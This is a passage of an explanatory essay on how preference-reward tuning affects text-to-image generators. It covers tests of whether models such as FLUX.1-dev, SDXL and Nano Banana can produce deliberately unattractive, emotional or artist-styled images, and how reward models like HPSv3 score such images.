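Ratings may have fallen because Black Forest Labs had already tuned FLUX.1-dev too far toward a preference reward, and further tuning continued the damage. They could also have fallen if the company had stopped at about the right point, leaving FLUX.1-dev close to the best result such a reward could produce. SRPO's success shows that much better images were possible, but it doesn't show that less tuning would have produced them.

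Companies can also avoid what happened in these experiments by looking at the pictures during tuning, combining several rewards, and stopping when people begin to prefer an earlier version. Shen and colleagues write that industry developers often adjust their reward models before using them, to get the look they want. If a commercial generator's images are still glossy after such checks, it may be because the people checking them liked the gloss.

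To tell these histories apart, someone would need to start with a model like flux-dev-raw, tune it on a preference reward, and save a version every few steps. People who hadn't worked on the method would then choose between the versions without knowing which was which. If the most popular version came before the skin turned waxy, the later tuning would have gone too far.

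## Whether the polish gives way when a user asks for something else

Asking a generator for a gloomy or blurred picture helps to separate two explanations for the glossy look. If developers made polish the default because most people like it, a clear request for something else should override it. If preference tuning has left the generator unable to make much else, its pictures will stay polished whatever the prompt.

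### Asking ten generators for unattractive pictures

The final version of *Position*, which Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, tests this directly. The researchers took 300 captions of everyday scenes from COCO and picked two to four of 12 visual qualities for each, such as lighting, colour, clarity and emotion. They then looked up how the rating guidelines for VisionReward, a reward model, describe a bad result for those qualities. Qwen3-VL, an Alibaba language model that also reads images, worked those descriptions into the caption. A caption about a skier, for example, became a request for heavy blur, noise and a chaotic composition.

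Each generator made one picture from the plain caption and one from the rewritten prompt. Qwen3-VL rated both on the requested qualities and chose the one that fitted the rewritten prompt better. Using the same model to write the prompts and judge the results is risky, but the researchers compared its judgements with people's and found strong agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

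The HPSv3 scores in the table rate both pictures against the plain caption, so they measure how good the pictures looked by ordinary standards. The plain-caption scores are calculated from the published changes. A large fall in either measure means the picture lost its polish.

| Generator | HPSv3, plain caption | HPSv3, rewritten prompt | Change in Qwen3-VL's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | −1.09 |
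| FLUX.1-dev tuned with DanceGRPO | 13.9 | 12.8 | −0.67 |
| FLUX.1-dev tuned with Pref-GRPO | 13.0 | 10.2 | −1.03 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 12.1 | 7.7 | −1.30 |
| SDXL | 8.5 | 4.4 | −1.14 |
| Playground v2.5 | 11.3 | 7.1 | −1.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 | −1.31 |
| The same, tuned on GenEval | 11.5 | 6.6 | −1.26 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | −1.12 |
| Google's Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 | −3.26 |

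The version of FLUX.1-dev tuned with DanceGRPO, ByteDance's method for raising reward scores, did worst. About 64% of the time, its picture for the rewritten prompt was no closer to the request than its picture for the plain caption. Even a slight improvement counted as a success, so the prompt's style instructions usually had no useful effect.

The three versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 give a cleaner comparison, because one research team tuned the same model on two different rewards. Tuning on GenEval, which checks for the right objects, barely changed how the model responded when asked for something else. After tuning on PickScore, its pictures kept more of their polish, so the choice of reward seems to matter more than reinforcement learning itself. The effect looks large on HPSv3, where the drop in score shrank from 5.2 points to 2.8, but the change in Qwen3-VL's ratings shrank by only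 about 14%. PickScore and HPSv3 may share some biases, which would exaggerate the difference on HPSv3.

FLUX.1 Krea followed the rewritten prompts best in its family, although Krea had also tuned it on human preferences. *Position* suggests two possible reasons. Krea started from a raw model and may have tuned it only lightly, which would support the idea that other developers tune too much. Alternatively, tuning on a few people's taste may have preserved more flexibility than tuning on an average would, which would support Krea's complaint about pooled taste. The test can't distinguish between these two explanations.

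The researchers also trained a LoRA add-on to make FLUX.1-dev follow such prompts, and their example images look much less polished than the original model's. If those examples are typical, FLUX.1-dev's polish is a strong default that a small amount of training can change.

### What the test says about commercial products

Nano Banana was the only closed commercial product in the table, and its images changed the most. Its images scored about the same on HPSv3 as those of FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1 Krea when the prompts were plain captions, but its average fell to 2.7, far below theirs, with the rewritten prompts. A drop like this is expected if a generator's polish is only a default.

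The worst result came from a research model, so the test is poor evidence that companies have tuned their products so heavily that they can't make plain images. It also doesn't show that Google tuned Nano Banana lightly, because a newer and larger system may be better at following long prompts, which could outweigh a strong tendency towards polish. *Position* says that OpenAI's GPT-Image also does well at both conventional and deliberately unattractive pictures, but two product lines are a small sample.

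The requests were also extreme, such as warped shapes or clashing colours. A generator could pass this test by rendering heavy blur on demand and still give people waxy skin when a user wants an ordinary phone picture. To test for that, researchers would have to ask for plain photographs in several wordings, from "a photo of" to "flat light, visible pores, cluttered background", and measure skin texture and background blur each time. If the gloss disappeared only with the most detailed wording, users could in principle avoid it, but most wouldn't know how.

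Software around the generator could also block such requests. Some generators accept a negative prompt, a list of things to keep out of the picture, and guidance then pushes the image away from that list. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) notes that developers' guides recommend such lists and that "ugly" is a common entry. If a product added a list like this to every request, the software would counteract a user's request for an ugly picture, even if preference tuning had done no harm.

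### Why reward models score the wrong picture higher

Guo and colleagues also tested the models that developers use as rewards. They gave each model the rewritten prompt and the two pictures, and counted how often it gave the higher score to the picture that Qwen3-VL had chosen as the better match. For comparison, they used CLIP and BLIP, which only measure how well an image fits a text. Four of the preference models began as versions of CLIP or BLIP.

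| Model | Trained on human preferences | Better match scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 97% |
| CLIP | No | 91% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76% |
| MPS | Yes | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 57% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38% |

HPSv3 did worse than guessing. In one example, the prompt asked for poor lighting and a noisy, low-quality image. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 11.56 and the one that matched the request 0.17.

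The test favored BLIP and CLIP, because the less polished picture was the right answer in about nine pairs out of ten, as CLIP's published accuracy and F1 scores imply. A model that consistently scored polished pictures lower would have done well regardless of the prompt. On a measure that corrects for this imbalance, where chance is 0.5, BLIP scored 0.89, CLIP 0.81, PickScore 0.71, HPSv2.1 0.53 and HPSv3 0.39, so the imbalance alone doesn't explain the gap. Prompt length is also unlikely to explain it, since BLIP and CLIP are small, older models and did well on the same prompts.

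A reward that favors clean pictures over the ones users asked for could easily teach a generator to ignore requests. The researchers' conference poster reports that HPSv3 favors clean but wrong pictures by 5.9 points. Suppose a base model follows a request for a dark, noisy picture 95% of the time and makes a clean one otherwise. With a penalty weight β of 1, preference tuning carried to its optimum would multiply the odds of a clean picture by e^5.9, or about 365, so the generator would make the clean picture 95% of the time. Tuning usually stops well short of the optimum, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

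The way HPSv3's developers collected its data may be part of the problem. According to *Position*, about 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40, and they had to pass a test of how well their choices agreed with those of professional artists. The developers then kept only image pairs on which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This removes careless ratings, but also the pairs on which people with different tastes disagreed. People also rarely ask for an unattractive picture in ordinary prompts. In most of the training pairs, the nicer picture probably matched the prompt acceptably too, so the model had little chance to learn what to do when attractiveness and the prompt conflict.

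### Munch, Matisse and angry faces

The same reward models give low scores to famous paintings. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while polished AI images typically get between 10 and 15. Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* got 1.73. Nano Banana's pictures for the plain captions averaged 12.1 with a standard deviation of 3.0, so the Matisse scored about three and a half standard deviations below their average.

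To check that these weren't two odd cases, the researchers scored about 10,000 works from LAPIS, a collection of art in many styles. The works scored significantly lower than AI images, and on some reward models they scored below even early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and DALL-E mini. The researchers also collected 2,928 photographs whose makers had deliberately used blur, darkness or distortion, and these ranked below the output of many AI models.

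These reward models learned mostly from AI images and photographs, so their training included few paintings. *Position* fairly replies that a generator tuned on such scores will avoid painterly styles whatever the reason paintings score low. But the low scores don't show that HPSv3 mispredicts its raters' choices. Many people who had to choose quickly between *The Scream* and a sunlit mountain lake might well pick the lake, in which case the low score predicts their votes accurately even though it is a bad measure of art.

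The results on emotion are harder to excuse, because an angry expression isn't a technical flaw. The researchers edited portraits to show different emotions and checked whether each model scored the matching portrait higher when the prompt asked for a negative emotion. HPSv3 did so for 19% of the prompts asking for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness, compared with 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP. In one set of four portraits of the same person, HPSv3 gave the happy face 14.6 and the frightened one 10.6. The DanceGRPO version of FLUX showed a similar bias when generating images, returning neutral or happy faces when the prompt asked for negative emotions.

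Guo and colleagues found something similar with political subjects. They gave the DanceGRPO version and FLUX.1 Krea the same prompts about topics such as pollution, censorship and inequality. By their account, the DanceGRPO version turned the criticism into something polished, while FLUX.1 Krea kept it. HPSv3 scored the polished picture higher in all 20 pairs.

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, the Southampton researchers found that optimizing PixArt-α's pictures of unattractive faces could likewise make the faces more attractive, despite the request. Another generator, SDXL-Turbo, followed the same request only weakly even before optimization. Its faces had an average estimated attractiveness of 0.49 out of 1, and optimizing the HPSv2.1 score raised that to 0.69. GPT-Image-2, a commercial model from 2026, did follow an instruction to make an attractive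 face unattractive.

The Southampton team also tried to fix the problem by adjusting each reward score for how attractive the face was, reasoning that attractiveness should count only when the user asks for it. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the correlation between attractiveness and score from 0.33 to 0.09 while changing the scores only slightly. A similar correction for saturation or smoothness seems feasible, but it would first require a reliable way to measure those traits.

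### Asking for a photograph by Dorothea Lange

A user can also ask for a plainer style less directly, by naming a photographer. In *Generative Style*, an essay for the photography magazine Aperture, Elcott and Trombley (2024) used the prompt "a photo of a farmer by Dorothea Lange". Lange photographed the rural poor of the United States during the Great Depression. An unnamed commercial service produced a "blandly attractive" picture that they thought belonged on a wine label. SDXL's picture suggested the period but not the photographer. Only a version of SDXL they had finetuned on about 1,000 of Lange's photographs produced the wrinkled skin, hard shadows and uneven exposure of the originals.

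*How Can Image-Makers Open Up AI’s Mysterious “Black Box”?*, a later Aperture essay by the same two authors, repeats the exercise with more generators, this time asking for a mother and child on the back of a truck. Default SDXL gave them airbrushed skin, white teeth and clean clothes, like a publicity still from an old Hollywood film. DALL-E 3, Grok and FLUX drew the bodies almost perfectly but came no closer to Lange's style. The finetuned SDXL muddled the hands and arms but got the style right. The authors think newer models have fixed the anatomy but made the style problem worse.

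They blame aesthetic scoring, which they describe as automatically strengthening images that rate well for beauty. They don't test this, and their first essay offers two other reasons. Most large AI companies have limited their models' ability to imitate particular artists because of copyright concerns, and a generic style is cheaper to get right than thousands of individual ones. A generator that avoids copying Lange for legal reasons would fail this test even if its developer had never used a preference score. Lange's photographs are also a tiny part of any set of billions of images, so a base model may never have learned what distinguishes them.

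Finetuning can't settle which explanation is right, because it supplies new examples of the style and so may have taught the model something new rather than uncovered something it had already learned. In one series for the photographer Gordon Parks, the strength of the add-on rose from zero to full in steps of 10%. The magazine-like colours and perfect exposure gradually gave way to grainy black and white, and near full strength the camera angle dropped so low that the subject towered over the viewer, as in many of Parks's own pictures. So the model could move a long way from its default, but the prompt alone hadn't been enough.

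Longer training eventually ruined the pictures. By the last of ten rounds, limbs were growing out of a bench and a boy's baseball cap had become a shapeless mass. The paper describes this as a battle against aesthetic scoring that went too far. A more ordinary explanation is overfitting, since a model trained too many times on the same thousand or so photographs often loses some of its general skill.

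### What newer models do with style requests

The generators in the Aperture essays are now old, but in *Beyond Starry Night*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several current ones on requests for Vincent van Gogh and the Chinese painter Qi Baishi. They first gave four open generators (FLUX, Qwen-Image, LongCat-Image and HunyuanImage) 1,000 neutral scene prompts for each artist. Three volunteers checked each picture for features that weren't in the prompt, and a feature counted if at least two of them saw it.

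About 55% of the Van Gogh pictures had a swirling sky like the one in *The Starry Night*, 52% had a saturated blue and yellow palette whatever the scene, and 17% had cypress trees that the prompt hadn't asked for. Of the pictures in the style of Qi Baishi, who is known for sparse ink painting, 45% had generic backgrounds of mountains, pines and mist.

When asked for a style such as Van Gogh's, these generators did drop their glossy default, but they moved to another default of thick paint and swirling skies. That look is nothing like waxy skin, so a bias towards gloss isn't needed to explain the narrowing. Reproductions of *The Starry Night* are common on the web, and guidance exaggerates whatever a name like "Van Gogh" makes more likely. A picture that fails to match an artist's style is therefore weak evidence about preference tuning.

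Xing and colleagues then compared six generators, including the commercial GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro, on four periods of Van Gogh's career. All six came closest to the paintings from Saint-Rémy, where Van Gogh painted *The Starry Night*, and were furthest from the more muted ones from Paris. The researchers' own system, which they built to avoid falling back on an artist's most famous work, had the same best and worst periods, so the Paris paintings may just be harder to match. The commercial models weren't consistently better than the open ones. For the Paris period, GPT-Image-2 was about level with the best open models and Nano Banana Pro was among the worst.

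Describing a style seems to work better than naming one. *Salvation Lies Within* (October 2026), a paper on fast image generators, turns a style into written instructions about palette, contrast and lighting. In its examples, GPT-Image-2.5-Flare follows the instructions across portraits, objects and scenes, and Nano-Banana-2-Lite does much the same. The researchers chose the examples and report no measurements for these two models, but the result matches Nano Banana's in the larger test. Current commercial generators can apparently depart from their default style when a prompt describes another one in detail.

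### Is a pleasing default a problem?

*Position* argues that an image generator is a creative tool, like Photoshop, and that a user's explicit request should come before average taste. It would seem absurd for an editing program to block blurring because most people like sharp pictures. The paper also warns of "reversed alignment", in which people adapt to the generator. A user who asks for images of grief or decay and keeps getting polished ones may come to accept polish as the standard for good output. Polished images then fill social media and shape the preferences of the next group of raters, whose ratings developers use to train new models.

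Nobody has tested this loop, and it could run the other way if raters come to dislike gloss as a sign of AI.

An obvious objection is that a default that pleases most people is sensible design, and that developers should remove faults such as blur and noise. The researchers respond that clarity is the only quality they tested that could count as a technical matter, and that photographers use blur on purpose to suggest movement or mood. They also say developers face no trade-off, because Nano Banana makes both conventionally good pictures and, on request, unattractive ones.

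That last answer is persuasive, but it also weakens the complaint as a criticism of commercial products. The paper accepts that a system may reasonably follow general taste by default as long as it follows explicit instructions to the contrary, and a leading product already did so in the paper's own test. The remaining disagreement is about people who give no instructions or can't put what they want into words. They get the default, so even a generator that follows detailed prompts perfectly doesn't help them much.

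Other critics object to using the majority's taste as a target even when users can override it. *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* argues that in art we don't want AI to match human values fully. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a workshop paper from the same 2026 conference, imagines a reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s. The model would have scored Édouard Manet's *Olympia* below the average academic painting, correctly predicting the public's reaction, but the picture later became famous. However, contemporaries also rejected many paintings that nobody has admired since, so a low score doesn't show that a picture is the next *Olympia*. An artist who already has such a picture in mind mainly needs a generator that will follow the description.
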